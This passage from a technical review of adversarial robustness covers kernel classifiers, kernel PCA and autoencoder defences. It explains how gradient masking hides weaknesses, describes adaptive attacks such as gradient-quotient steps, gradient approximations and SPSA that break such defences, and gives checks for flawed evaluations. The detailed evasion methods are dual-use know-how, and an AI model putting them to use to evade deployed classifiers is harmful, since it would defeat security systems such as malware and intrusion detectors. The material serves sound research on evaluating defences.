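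Han and Rubinstein describe the predictor's correlation with attack success as strong, but the predictor can be far off for a particular pair of classes. For one SVM on postal digits, the predictor was 98.3%, but the attack turned only 8.0% of 1s into 0s. For an SVM on 5s and 7s, it was 0.2% while the attack succeeded on 41.8% of 5s.

They attribute the failures to the direction of the gradient. Lowering the score makes an input less similar to its own class, but not necessarily more similar to the other. With a narrow kernel, there is a wide, flat gap between the classes where the score is close to zero, and an input that enters it can get stuck or drift away from the boundary. They demonstrated this on a two-dimensional toy dataset with two SVMs, both of which had 100% test accuracy. Two points that reached the boundary under the wider kernel either moved away from it or took many more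 steps under the narrower one.

### Robustness or a failing attack

Han and Rubinstein then designed a better attack for classifiers with more than two classes. Such a classifier computes a score for each class and picks the highest. Write f₁ for the highest score and f₂ for the second highest. Ordinary gradient descent lowers f₁, but near a flat region f₂ may fall as well, and the order of the classes stays the same. Their gradient-quotient attack lowers f₁/f₂ instead. By the quotient rule, its step points along

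$$-\nabla\!\left(\frac{f_1}{f_2}\right) = \frac{f_1\nabla f_2 - f_2\nabla f_1}{f_2^2}.$$

If f₁ is 1 and f₂ is 0.01, the second class's gradient gets 100 times the weight of the first's. With a narrow kernel, the second class's small score makes its gradient small, and the quotient compensates for that.

On ten-class MNIST with σ = 1, gradient descent fooled the SVM on about 24% of the digits. The quotient attack fooled it on 100%, with an average total pixel change of 17.8, compared with 17.7 for the digits on which gradient descent succeeded. The quotient attack's success rate stayed at 100% for every kernel width tested between σ = 7.07 and σ = 0.22. The narrow kernel had appeared robust because gradient descent failed to find adversarial examples that existed at about the same size.

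The quotient attack did less well on postal digits, where success rose from 38.2% to 71.2%. The second-highest score, f₂, was always negative there, so the attack's step raised f₁ along with f₂, which works against the attacker. Han and Rubinstein met the same obstacle when they tried to make other MNIST digits pass as 0s. They partly got round it by turning a digit into a 6 first and then into a 0. This doubled the success rate, so the direct route had again missed adversarial examples that existed.

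For two classes, the setting of the table above, the attack cannot be used at all, because f₂ is just −f₁ and the quotient is always −1. Han and Rubinstein's experiments therefore do not settle how much of the two-class gain is real. But an attacker can apply the same idea inside the sum. In the two-point example, the sign of z depends only on which of the two kernel values is larger, so the attacker can compare their logarithms:

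$$\ln k(-1,x) - \ln k(1,x) = \frac{(x-1)^2-(x+1)^2}{2\sigma^2} = -\frac{2x}{\sigma^2}.$$

This is a straight line that crosses zero at the true boundary. At σ = 0.1 its slope is −200 everywhere, and nothing rounds to zero because the formula contains no exponentials. With many training inputs, the attacker could sum the positively weighted terms and the negatively weighted terms separately, then compare the logarithms of the two sums. The result is no longer a straight line, and any constant in the score complicates the method, but the gradient of each logarithm does not fade with distance from the training inputs.

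Some of the gain from narrow kernels may still be real. Yadav and colleagues used newer attacks and also measured higher robustness with shorter length scales. They acknowledge that their main attacks were developed for neural networks and may overestimate the robustness of kernel methods, but they think this is unlikely.

### Repairing the attack

Each source of masking has a standard remedy. For a step with no useful gradient, Athalye and colleagues run the real defence forwards and replace the step with a smooth approximation only when computing the gradient. If the transformation g is a purifier, whose output is close to its input, the approximation can be as crude as g(x) ≈ x:

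$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla f \;\text{ evaluated at } g(x).$$

In the rounding example, this gives the pixel a slope of −1 instead of 0. The attacker raises the pixel step by step, the rounded value jumps at 0.5, and the label flips. These gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more steps. Athalye and colleagues found that using the approximation in the forward pass as well made the attack far weaker or completely ineffective, presumably because the attacker is then attacking a different classifier.

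Averaging the gradient over many draws works against a random defence, but it is slow. Using 100 draws cuts the noise by a factor of ten and takes 100 times as much computation as a single draw.

If the defence passes the input through a long optimisation loop g before the classifier f, the attacker can restrict the search to inputs that g returns unchanged. Athalye and colleagues write the input as x = h(v), where h is a differentiable function and g(h(v)) = h(v) for every v. The attacker can then compute gradients through f(h(v)) without differentiating through the loop.

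Numerical problems often require a different loss. In the ballot study, one network had a robust accuracy of 64% under the attack with the usual loss, at an unlimited budget. When the researchers replaced that loss with the difference between the two raw scores, robust accuracy was 0% at a budget of only 4/255. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) derives a loss scaling factor that minimises rounding errors in the gradient.

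An attacker can also do without gradients. Uesato and colleagues used a method called SPSA, which moves every pixel up or down by a small amount h according to a random pattern Δ of +1s and −1s, and then does the reverse. The estimated gradient is

$$\hat g = \frac{L(x+h\Delta) - L(x-h\Delta)}{2h}\,\Delta,$$

averaged over many patterns. Because the probes have a finite length, they can see across a jump. With h = 0.1, the rounding defence gives different outputs at 0.35 and 0.55, so the attacker learns to raise the pixel.

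Gradient-free search can also fail. At −1 in the narrow-kernel example, probes of equal length to the left and right return the same value, apart from rounding error, because the bump is symmetrical. In single precision, the other training input has no effect on the comparison until the probes are about 0.92 long, when they almost reach the boundary. SPSA with short probes would fail here as the gradient attack does, and a researcher might take the agreement between the two attacks as confirmation of robustness.

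These techniques work best when applied to the complete system. Uesato and colleagues warn against relying on attacks transferred from the undefended classifier. If the defended classifier has different weaknesses, it will look robust even if it isn't.

### How many defences survived

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2018 that were said to withstand white-box attacks but had no proof of robustness. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the other two were forms of adversarial training. The new attacks broke six of the seven completely and the seventh partly.

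After that, researchers began to test their own defences with adaptive attacks, but the results were not much better. The 13 broken defences that NIST cites come from *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). Nearly all of them had come with an adaptive evaluation, but Tramèr and colleagues still lowered the accuracy of every one, in most cases to that of a model without the defence.

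"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" broke 13 defences without new techniques, using simpler attacks than those in the original papers. In seven cases, part of the solution was to attack the full defence, or something close to it, including any preprocessing. In five it was to use a different optimisation method, and in five to use a loss that consistently rises as the attack gets closer to success. A common mistake in the original evaluations was to reuse an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

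Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy worked on all 13 defences. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested this with the language models of early 2025. The agent that did best on textbook-style exercises broke 75% of them but only 13% of defences taken from real research code. A stronger model broke 21% of the real defences.

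### Signs of a broken evaluation

A few checks can expose a failing attack without a better one to compare it with. The simplest is to remove the limit on how much the attack can change the image. An attacker who can change every pixel freely can submit a picture of a different digit, so robust accuracy must fall to zero for any classifier that recognises more than one class. If accuracy stays above zero, the attack is failing. The narrow-kernel attack in single precision fails this check.

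An attack's success rate should also rise with the budget, because a larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows. The ballot network's results contradicted this too, as its measured robust accuracy rose from 17% at 4/255 to 30% at 8/255 and 65% at 16/255.

Iterative attacks should do better than single-step ones, so when a single step does better, the iterative attack has probably got stuck. Random sampling should not find adversarial examples that a gradient attack missed.

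An attacker with less information should not do better than one with more. Yadav and colleagues tested this by comparing SPSA, which uses less information, with a white-box attack on classifiers built on random features, which approximate a kernel with many waves of random frequency. With the Gaussian kernel, SPSA found fewer adversarial examples than the white-box attack, as expected. With the Laplacian kernel it found substantially more, so the white-box figures had overstated robustness. They attribute this to the very high frequencies that the Laplacian kernel sometimes produces. When a wave oscillates that fast, the slope at one point is a poor guide to the effect of a step long enough to be useful.

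Han and Rubinstein's results show the same warning sign. When they ran the quotient attack on one SVM and tested the resulting digits on another SVM trained on different data, 65% to 72% succeeded. Gradient descent with full access to an SVM of the same kind succeeded only 24% of the time, with twice as many steps.

Software is another source of error. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) found that the PGD code in the four most widely used Python libraries returned the last point of the search even when only an earlier point had fooled the classifier. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) compared 102 attacks and scored each by how close it came to the best result any of them achieved. On CIFAR-10, a version of PGD with automatic step sizes scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another. Cinà and colleagues trace such gaps to details like the number of restarts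 and the choice of loss.

Standard sets of attacks make such mistakes less likely. The best known, AutoAttack, combines three gradient-based attacks with a gradient-free random search. According to a review in *Auto-ART* (2026), its designers re-tested more than 50 defended models and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case, often by over ten percentage points. However, if a transformation has no gradient, only the random search can work.

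Some papers present a smooth plot of the loss as evidence that gradients are usable. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded every step of PGD attacks on networks trained to recognise clothing. Adversarially trained networks with quite different robust accuracies had similar loss curves, and their gradients were about equally consistent from step to step. A smooth loss may help an attack work, but it does not measure how robust the model is.

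### Why passing every check is not a certificate

An attack can pass these checks and still miss adversarial examples at the budget that matters. *Keep It Real* (2025) ran a 400-step PGD attack with a large budget on several purifiers based on image compression. One withstood the attack, which the paper attributes to gradient masking. The others failed, so the paper argues that their robustness at smaller budgets is more likely to be genuine. Their failure is some evidence for this, but the two-point example shows how such evidence can mislead.

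Suppose an attacker on the σ = 0.1 classifier uses double precision, takes steps of one tenth of the gradient and tries 20 random starting points within the budget. With a budget of 3, a third of the possible starting points already lie beyond the boundary, so the attack succeeds more than 99.9% of the time. With a budget of 1.05, an adversarial example still exists, but the steps are too small to cross the flat region. The attack then succeeds only if a starting point lands in the 0.05 beyond the boundary, which has a 38% chance of happening in 20 tries. The large-budget check therefore passes because of the random starts, even though the gradient is useless at both budgets. Sampling many more points would expose the problem in one dimension, but is much less likely to in the 784 dimensions of a digit image.

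Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) caution in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that their evaluation checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that an ineffective defence may pass it. They also point out that masking can stop an attack without shrinking the set of adversarial examples. Because one working attack is enough to break a defence, a defender has to show that none exists, which no number of failed attacks can establish.

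Unlike a failed attack, a certificate establishes robustness, but with a narrow kernel the stability bound covers only very small changes. The robustness of a real kernel classifier is unknown for changes larger than the certified radius but smaller than the smallest successful change any attack has found.

Even a correct robust accuracy is an average over test inputs. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) notes that a figure such as 90% at a budget of 4/255 gives no information about the inputs that are easiest to attack, and it proposes audits to find those inputs directly.

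## Attack experiments on kernel features

Nobody appears to have published an attack, adaptive or otherwise, on kernel PCA as an input defence. Searches of arXiv and the wider web found no such tests on images, malware, network traffic, industrial process data or image denoising, though they could have missed a thesis or a paper in a medical journal. The best evidence concerns related models, and most of it comes from Yadav and colleagues' large comparison of kernel classifiers with neural networks.

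### The missing test

Bhagoji and colleagues may have come closest. In a seminar talk in autumn 2016, they listed kernel PCA, linear PCA and random projections among the methods they had tried, and asked whether their defence works with methods other than PCA. Their slides show no results for kernel PCA, and by the following year they were suggesting it as future work.

Kernel PCA is also used in at least one field with real attackers. In *Intrusion Detection System Using PCA and Kernel PCA Methods*, Elkhadir, Chougdali and Benattou compared it with linear PCA for condensing network traffic data before a classifier decides whether the traffic is normal. They aimed to remove redundant information, not to stop an intruder who shapes traffic to look normal. Their classifiers, nearest neighbours and decision trees, would also make a gradient attack awkward. A decision tree's output jumps from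 one label to another, so an attacker would need a smooth substitute or a gradient-free search.

Work on denoising does not fill the gap either. Czaja and Ji (2026), in *Comparative Analysis in Pre-image Algorithms of Kernel PCA*, benchmarked methods for reconstructing images from kernel PCA components and added two neural networks. They call these models adversarial because a second network learns to tell real images from generated ones, which is unrelated to evasion attacks. One of the two was more robust to noise than the older methods, but random noise is a much weaker test than a gradient-based attack.

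The missing experiment would take little computation. With 10,000 training digits of 784 pixels each, one gradient step through kernel PCA needs 10,000 kernel values. Computing the distances for these takes roughly eight million multiplications, which an ordinary computer does in a fraction of a second.

### Early attacks on kernel classifiers

A Gaussian-kernel SVM computes the same kind of score as a linear classifier on kernel PCA components, so attacks on SVMs are relevant to kernel PCA defences. Early results from these attacks were discouraging.

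Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, used gradient descent to disguise malicious PDF files. They varied the attacker's knowledge of the detector and freedom to alter a file, and concluded that such detectors are easy to evade. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) reports that plain gradient descent works against kernel classifiers in general. An attacker who lacks the real decision function can still evade the target reliably by using a substitute classifier trained on substitute data.

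A 2021 master's thesis by T. T. Wang at MIT, *Adversarial Examples in Simpler Settings*, looked at SVMs with linear and Gaussian kernels. According to Yadav and colleagues, who consider it the closest earlier work to their own, Wang found that they are not robust. Yadav and colleagues nevertheless conclude that kernel classifiers are natively more robust than neural networks. (Arjun Bhagoji, who proposed the PCA defence in 2017, is one of the five authors.)

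### Kernel machines against neural networks

Yadav and colleagues trained kernel machines, which score each class c with a weighted sum over the n training inputs:

$$f_c(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_{ic}\,k(x_i, x).$$

The experiments used three methods to choose the weights. Kernel ridge regression minimises the squared error, kernel logistic regression minimises the cross-entropy loss that most neural networks use, and a kernel SVM minimises a loss that is zero for training inputs far enough on the correct side of the boundary. The experiments tested each method with the Gaussian kernel and with the Laplacian kernel, exp(−‖x−y‖/σ).

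For comparison, they trained fully connected networks and LeNet, a small convolutional network. They chose each model's settings by its accuracy on clean validation images, so they did not tune the kernels for robustness. They attacked every model with 100 steps of PGD and with AutoPGD, which adjusts its own step size, and reported the lower of the two robust accuracies.

Most of the experiments used three sets of small greyscale images, each with ten classes: FashionMNIST (clothing), KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) and QMNIST (digits). As the attack budget grew, the kernel machines lost accuracy more slowly than networks trained in the standard way. The gap reached about 40 percentage points with ten classes and 70 with two. Accuracy on clean images was usually similar. LeNet was slightly ahead of kernel ridge regression, while a Laplacian SVM beat the fully connected network by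 0.6 points on FashionMNIST.

Gaussian logistic regression was 70.3 points more accurate than the fully connected network at telling T-shirts from bags under an ℓ∞ budget of 20/255. This gap is an extreme case, since it comes from one of 45 pairs of clothing classes and the largest budget used for two-class tasks.

A large gap in accuracy can also come from a modest difference in distance. Suppose the nearest adversarial example to every image were 15/255 away for the network and 25/255 away for the kernel machine. The gap in accuracy at 20/255 would be 100 points, although the distance for the kernel machine is only 1.7 times as large.

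The distances are therefore more informative. Yadav and colleagues estimated the smallest successful change for several hundred images in each dataset by repeatedly narrowing the range of budgets between a failed attack and a successful one. For the median Japanese character, fooling logistic regression took nearly twice as large a change as fooling an adversarially trained network. Logistic regression was also ahead for the median clothing image, but that comparison used only images that every model classified correctly. It therefore leaves out errors on unaltered images, and logistic regression makes more of these than most of the other models.

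### The comparison with adversarial training

The most surprising figures are for KMNIST at a budget of 40/255. They are robust accuracies, and guessing would get about 10%.

| Model | Adversarially trained | Robust accuracy at 40/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian kernel logistic regression | no | 73.4% |
| LeNet | yes, at 16/255 | 28.0% |
| Fully connected network | yes, at 16/255 | 20.1% |
| Gaussian kernel SVM | no | 16.2% |
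| Gaussian kernel ridge regression | no | 12.5% |

A model trained without adversarial examples beat both adversarially trained networks by more than 45 points. However, Yadav and colleagues trained those networks against a budget of 16/255, and the results in the table are for attacks at 40/255. Networks trained at 40/255 might do much better. Moving all 784 pixels by 40/255 is also a large change, with an ℓ2 length of 4.4, about three times the level at which Bhagoji and colleagues thought people start to notice changes to digits.

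The other two Gaussian kernel machines did worse than the adversarially trained networks, so the kernel alone cannot explain the result. Logistic regression also had low accuracy on clean images, and on clothing only its adversarially trained version was less accurate.

Kernel ridge regression did better against ℓ2 attacks. With the Laplacian kernel, it roughly matched a fully connected network and a LeNet that had both been adversarially trained at an ℓ2 budget of 1. On two-class tasks, which model did best depended on the norm and the pair of classes.

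These results conflict less with the early attacks than they seem to, because a classifier can be harder to evade than a neural network and still be evaded by a large enough change. Biggio and colleagues asked whether an attacker can evade a kernel classifier, and the Gaussian SVM's 16.2% accuracy in the table suggests that attackers still can at large budgets. Yadav and colleagues mostly asked whether evasion takes a larger change than it would for a neural network.

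### Whether the attacks were strong enough

Kernel machines with narrow kernels can stop a gradient attack without being robust, so it is important to test them with strong attacks. Yadav and colleagues repeated their tests with SPSA, a gradient-free search, and found evidence of gradient masking only in the classifiers built from Laplacian random features.

This is reassuring, but every attack in the study, including SPSA, maximised the cross-entropy loss, so a weakness in that loss would affect all of them. Yadav and colleagues used only the cross-entropy version of AutoPGD from AutoAttack, whose three other attacks might have exposed such a weakness.

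The cross-entropy loss turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. The attack pushes the correct class's score down and each wrong class's score up in proportion to its probability. If a neural network gives the correct class a score of 10, the runner-up 6 and the other eight classes 0, the runner-up gets 98% of the upward push, which is what the attacker wants.

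Kernel ridge regression usually produces much smaller scores, because it fits targets such as 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. With scores of 1, 0.6 and eight zeros, the runner-up gets only 19% of the upward push, and the rest goes to classes that are unlikely to overtake the correct one. Multiplying all the scores by 10 would raise the runner-up's share to 98% without changing any prediction.

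The ten-class results may therefore favour kernel machines, though nobody has measured by how much. The two-class results do not have this problem because there is only one wrong class to push towards, so the 70-point gap between T-shirts and bags must have another cause.

Han and Rubinstein's quotient attack, which also targets the runner-up class, would be a useful addition. It removed the apparent advantage of narrow kernels on ten-class MNIST, which Yadav and colleagues also measured.

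Yadav and colleagues trained ridge regression with Matérn kernels ranging from the Laplacian, the roughest they tried, to the Gaussian, the smoothest. They found that smoother kernels were less robust. The stability bound for kernel PCA would suggest the reverse, because a small change to an input moves it much further in the Laplacian kernel's feature space than in the Gaussian's.

Vanishing gradients are a less likely explanation for the Laplacian kernel. In the example with training inputs at −1 and +1 and σ = 0.1, the Gaussian kernel between them is about 10⁻⁸⁷, which single precision rounds to zero, but the Laplacian kernel is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, which single precision can store. The bound may be too loose to predict which kernel is more robust. Smoothness alone doesn't explain the results either, because with logistic regression the Gaussian kernel was more robust than the Laplacian.

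The largest ℓ∞ budget in the ten-class tests was 55/255, which is too small for another check on the attack. At about 128/255, an attacker can turn any image into the same uniform grey, so a working attack must reduce accuracy to around 10% if the classes are of equal size. Accuracy well above that would show that the attack had failed for some reason other than the kernel machine's robustness.

### Colour photographs and tabular data

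Kernel machines have a smaller advantage on harder images. Yadav and colleagues picked five random pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, and kernel machines beat the fully connected network on four of them, by at most 4 points. LeNet was about as robust as the kernel machines under ℓ2 attacks and more robust under ℓ∞ attacks. These results seem to conflict with their summary, where they describe kernel machines as consistently more robust than both kinds of network on CIFAR-10.

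The researchers say they limited the range of their tests because kernel machines can compete with neural networks in clean accuracy only on simpler data, and a defence for photographs would first have to classify photographs well. On the simpler data, WideResNet, which is much bigger than LeNet and more accurate on clean images, lost accuracy faster than LeNet as the attack budget grew.

For tabular data, Yadav and colleagues used records of personal income, bank marketing and phishing websites. An attacker cannot change such records freely, because some columns hold whole numbers or categories and some combinations of values are impossible. The researchers therefore used an attack called CaFA, which first learns rules from the data, such as which values never occur together. It then alters a record and uses a logic solver to adjust the result so that it obeys the rules. They conclude that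 kernel machines are more robust on tabular data as well.

That conclusion matters for kernel PCA because tabular data have no spatial layout for a convolutional network to exploit, and a kernel method is a realistic choice. The attack budgets were 0.01, 0.03 and 0.075, so the result covers small changes. Yadav and colleagues leave for future work a comparison with gradient-boosted trees, which often beat neural networks on tabular data.

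### Shrinking components and dropping them

Kernel PCA followed by a linear classifier is a kernel machine. Its score is a weighted sum over the training inputs, but the weights must be a combination of the q components the defender kept. Kernel ridge regression uses every component and shrinks the small ones.

Write uᵢ for the eigenvectors of the kernel matrix, λᵢ for its eigenvalues, y for the list of training labels and λ for the ridge penalty. The predictions of ridge regression on the training inputs are

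$$\sum_{i} \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\lambda}\,(u_i^\top y)\,u_i.$$

An ordinary least-squares classifier on q kernel PCA components gives the same sum, except that the factor λᵢ/(λᵢ + λ) becomes 1 for the first q components and 0 for the rest. (Yadav and colleagues do not centre the kernel matrix as kernel PCA does, so their components differ somewhat.)

Suppose there are five components, and each would add 1 to an input's score if the classifier used it in full. The ridge penalty is 1, and kernel PCA keeps the three components whose eigenvalues are at least 1. The weight is the classifier's coefficient on the kernel PCA feature.

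| Eigenvalue | Ridge: share kept | Ridge: weight | Kernel PCA: share kept | Kernel PCA: weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

For a Gaussian kernel, the certified radius is proportional to the score divided by the length of the weight vector. That ratio is 2.5/0.66, or 3.8, for ridge regression and 3/1.05, or 2.8, for kernel PCA. Kernel PCA has the smaller radius because it keeps its last component at full strength, and that component's small eigenvalue requires a large weight. Ridge regression halves that weight but also puts small weights on two components that kernel PCA removes.

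Moving the cut-off has a larger effect than changing the method. If kernel PCA keeps only two components, its ratio rises from 2.8 to 6.0, and ridge regression with a penalty of 10 has a ratio of 7.3. The gain is useful only if the classifier can still classify accurately without the information in the weaker components. These ratios also apply to the certificate, and the true distance to the boundary may behave differently.

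In Yadav and colleagues' experiments, the ridge penalty hardly affected robustness until it was very large, when it increased robustness but lowered clean accuracy. If dropping components works like shrinking them, a defender who keeps most of the useful components should expect little extra robustness from dropping the rest. The robustness that Yadav and colleagues measured would then come mainly from the kernel, its width and the training loss, none of which requires kernel PCA.

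The success of logistic regression may also be a case of shrinking. Yadav and colleagues searched over its kernel width and its learning rate but do not list a ridge penalty for it. Gradient descent that stops early has a similar effect to a penalty. With a squared loss and step size η, the share of component i that the model has learned after t steps is

$$1-(1-\eta\lambda_i)^t.$$

If ηλᵢ is 0.5 for one component and 0.001 for another, the model has learned almost all of the first after 20 steps but only 2% of the second. Training with the logistic loss does not follow this formula exactly, but the model would still learn the large components first for the same reason. If training stopped at this point, the model would be less accurate on clean images and less sensitive to small components, which fits the reported pattern. Comparing the same model after different numbers of steps would test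 this explanation.

None of this applies directly when the classifier behind kernel PCA is a neural network, because a network can put large weights on any component it receives. It also doesn't apply directly when the defender turns the components back into an image, because Yadav and colleagues didn't test this pre-image step.

In their tests of Gaussian random features, which approximate a kernel with random waves, robustness was low with few features and rose steadily as the number grew (the ten-class tests used between 10,000 and 60,000). Exact kernel PCA is slow on large datasets, so a defender may prefer such an approximation, but one good enough for clean accuracy may be too coarse to preserve robustness. Hassani and Javanmard had predicted from theory that extra random features would hurt robustness. Yadav and colleagues suspect that this prediction depends on an unrealistic assumption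 about the features.

### Kernels that learn from the labels

Kernel PCA doesn't use the labels, so it may keep components that do not help classification and drop some that do. Recursive Feature Machines address this by learning which directions in the input matter. They replace k(x, z) with k(√M x, √M z), where the matrix M stretches some directions and shrinks others. After each round of training, they set M to the average of ∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ over the training inputs, using the trained model f, and train again with the new kernel.

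If the classifier's output changes only with the first pixel, M stretches that direction and sets all the others to zero. This removes the attacker's access to directions that the classifier did not use. It also makes the kernel more sensitive along the directions that remain if M stretches them. The Gaussian stability bound becomes

$$\|\varphi(x+\delta)-\varphi(x)\| \le \frac{\|\sqrt{M}\,\delta\|}{\sigma},$$

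which is largest when δ lies along the direction that M stretches most.

In Yadav and colleagues' tests, Recursive Feature Machines were nearly as robust as ordinary kernel machines and often more accurate on clean data. But when feature learning improved clean accuracy, plain ridge regression was often more robust than the Recursive Feature Machine, and further rounds of learning reduced robustness in the Laplacian version. This resembles linear PCA, where the best attack stays within the components the defender kept.

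The benefit was clearest on SVHN, a set of colour photographs of house numbers. Learning M raised the Gaussian kernel machine's accuracy by 20 points and made it the best model on that dataset. Ordinary kernel PCA has no comparable way to adapt its kernel to the labels, so its accuracy would probably be as low as the weaker kernel's.

Yadav and colleagues also developed a form of adversarial training for kernel machines. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, a linear approximation says that the attacker can change a score by at most ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. For two classes, they therefore add a penalty to the training loss:

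$$\min_f \; \sum_i \Big[\ell_i(f(x_i)) + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla f(x_i)\|_1\Big] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|f\|^2.$$

This made Gaussian logistic regression more robust, and the resulting model was the most robust for individual images on all three greyscale datasets. But training a ten-class version took about a day, compared with 30 seconds for the ordinary model.

The penalty rewards small gradients at the training inputs whether or not the boundary is far away. In the two-point example with σ = 0.1, the slope at −1 is about 10⁻⁸⁵, so the penalty would be practically zero even if the boundary were only 0.29 away. Yadav and colleagues used length scales between 1 and 4, which may avoid slopes this small. An attack on this model still needs more safeguards than usual, because training with the penalty suppresses the gradients that a gradient attack follows.

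Other researchers have put kernel-like units inside neural networks. A radial-basis unit computes the distance from its input to a learned centre and responds less as that distance grows, whereas an ordinary unit computes a weighted sum that keeps growing as the input moves in the direction of the unit's weights. *A Kernelized Manifold Mapping to Diminish the Effect of Adversarial Perturbations* (Taghanaki et al., 2019) applies a radial-basis mapping to the features of a convolutional network. The mapping is meant to separate the classes widely enough that a small change cannot move an input across the boundary.

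They tested the mapping on MNIST, on chest X-rays and on outlining skin lesions in photographs. The attacks included targeted and untargeted gradient methods and methods that use no gradients. They also compared the mapping with several defences that do not rely on gradient masking. They report better resistance to attack and no loss of accuracy on clean images.

Like narrow Gaussian kernels, radial-basis units can mask gradients because their response is almost flat far from the centre. It was therefore sensible to include gradient-free attacks, though they can fail in the same flat regions. Comparing the logarithms of the units' responses would help an attacker here too.

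These units provide only indirect evidence about kernel PCA because they come after convolutional layers, which can amplify a small change to the pixels before it reaches the kernel. If those layers can stretch a change by a factor of 20, the stability bound guarantees no more protection against pixel changes for a kernel of width σ than for a kernel of width σ/20 on the raw image.

### Self-attention as a form of kernel PCA

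Transformers are the networks behind most current language models and many image classifiers. In *Unveiling the Hidden Structure of Self-Attention via Kernel Principal Component Analysis*, Teo and Nguyen (2024) argue that self-attention, the core operation of a transformer, projects its inputs onto kernel principal components. They use this connection to design RPC-Attention, a more robust version of self-attention.

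In an image transformer, each patch of the image produces three vectors, known as a query, a key and a value. The output for a query q is a weighted average of the values of all N patches:

$$h = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{k(q,k_j)}{\sum_{j'} k(q,k_{j'})}\,v_j, \qquad k(q,k_j) = \exp\!\left(\frac{q^\top k_j}{\sqrt D}\right),$$

where D is the length of the query and key vectors. Teo and Nguyen treat the keys as the training inputs of kernel PCA and the query as a new input. If aⱼ is the weight of key j in a component, and ā is the average of those weights, the projection of q onto that component has exactly the form above when the corresponding entry of the value vector is

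$$v_j = \frac{a_j-\bar a}{g(k_j)}, \qquad g(k_j)=\sum_{j'} k(k_j,k_{j'}).$$

The algebra does not show that real transformers do this, because they learn their values from data and may not learn these particular ones. Teo and Nguyen report two measurements from a small image transformer. In the first, a projection error falls during training. They calculate this error as the squared length of the query in feature space minus the squared length of the output, so it could also fall just because the queries become shorter in that space.

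The second measurement calculates the weights aⱼ from the learned values and tests whether those weights form an eigenvector of the kernel matrix, as kernel PCA requires. The test passes almost perfectly, but the values cannot determine the weights, because adding the same number to every aⱼ leaves the values unchanged. The formula for the weights therefore uses the inverse of a matrix that has no inverse. A computer may still return an answer because of rounding, and that answer can be almost the same number for every key. A vector of equal weights is always an eigenvector of a centred kernel matrix, with eigenvalue zero, so the test could pass for any learned values.

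RPC-Attention changes the attention formula, which can help even if this interpretation is wrong. It builds on robust PCA, which usually splits a table of data into a simple part, made of a few components, and a sparse part that contains large errors in a few entries. Teo and Nguyen report that it improves on ordinary attention in image classification, image segmentation and language modelling. They also tested it against white-box and black-box attacks on ImageNet (a large set of photographs), 15 kinds of image corruption, and an attack that swaps words in text.

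Sparse errors describe a few corrupted patches well but describe an ℓ∞ attack poorly, because the attack can change every pixel slightly. Such a change probably affects nearly all entries of the resulting keys. Robust PCA would then have no obvious way to separate the attacker's change from the image.

RPC-Attention also lets an attacker change the components, which kernel PCA as an input defence would not. The input defence's components come from training data and stay fixed when someone submits an image. In self-attention, the keys come from the submitted image, so altering the image changes both the components and the point projected onto them.

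## Attack experiments on autoencoders and later purifiers

Unlike kernel PCA, autoencoders used as input defences have faced attacks since 2014. Several did very well against attackers who ignored the defence, but lost nearly all their accuracy when attackers took it into account.

### How a denoising autoencoder works

A denoising autoencoder D learns to turn noisy copies of the training images back into the originals. Kalaria, Hazra and Chakrabarti (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Purification using Denoising AutoEncoders*, train theirs by minimising

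$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|D(x+\sigma n)-x\big\|^2,$$

where n is random Gaussian noise. They draw a new noise level σ each time so that D does not specialise in one level. The defender then places D in front of an existing classifier f, and the system computes f(D(x)).

A one-dimensional example shows how this can help. Suppose the data are the points −1 and +1, equally common, and σ is always 0.5. The denoiser with the smallest expected error returns an average of the two points, weighted by how likely each is to have produced the noisy input. Here that average is D(x) = tanh(4x), which sends −0.5 to −0.96. If f has a badly placed boundary at −0.8, a change of only 0.2 flips the label of −1. With the denoiser in front, the input has to reach −0.27 before D(x) passes −0.8, so the smallest successful change rises to 0.73. A classifier with its boundary at 0 gains nothing, because D(0) = 0.

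The denoiser can also mask the gradient, since the slope of tanh(4x) at −1 is only about 0.005.

With real images, D only approximates the best denoiser, and it was trained on random noise, not on changes chosen to make it fail, so an attacker can search for inputs that it handles badly. D consists of the same kinds of layers as f, so f(D(x)) is a deeper neural network, and a white-box attacker can run PGD or the Carlini-Wagner attack on it as on any other network.

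### The first test, in 2014

Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, tried both kinds of attack. They computed adversarial examples for four small MNIST networks, which fooled each network almost every time. For each network, they trained an autoencoder to turn these examples back into the original digits and leave clean digits unchanged.

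The autoencoders cut error on the old adversarial digits from about 100% to between 2.2% and 2.7%, while raising error on clean digits by at most about 0.3 percentage points. An autoencoder trained on one network's adversarial examples also protected the other networks, with errors of up to 9.2%.

Then Gu and Rigazio attacked each autoencoder and its classifier as a single network. The attack worked again, and for all four networks it needed smaller changes than it had without the autoencoder. On their per-pixel measure, the average distortion fell by 60% for the convolutional network, from 0.095 to 0.038, and by 41% to 56% for the other three.

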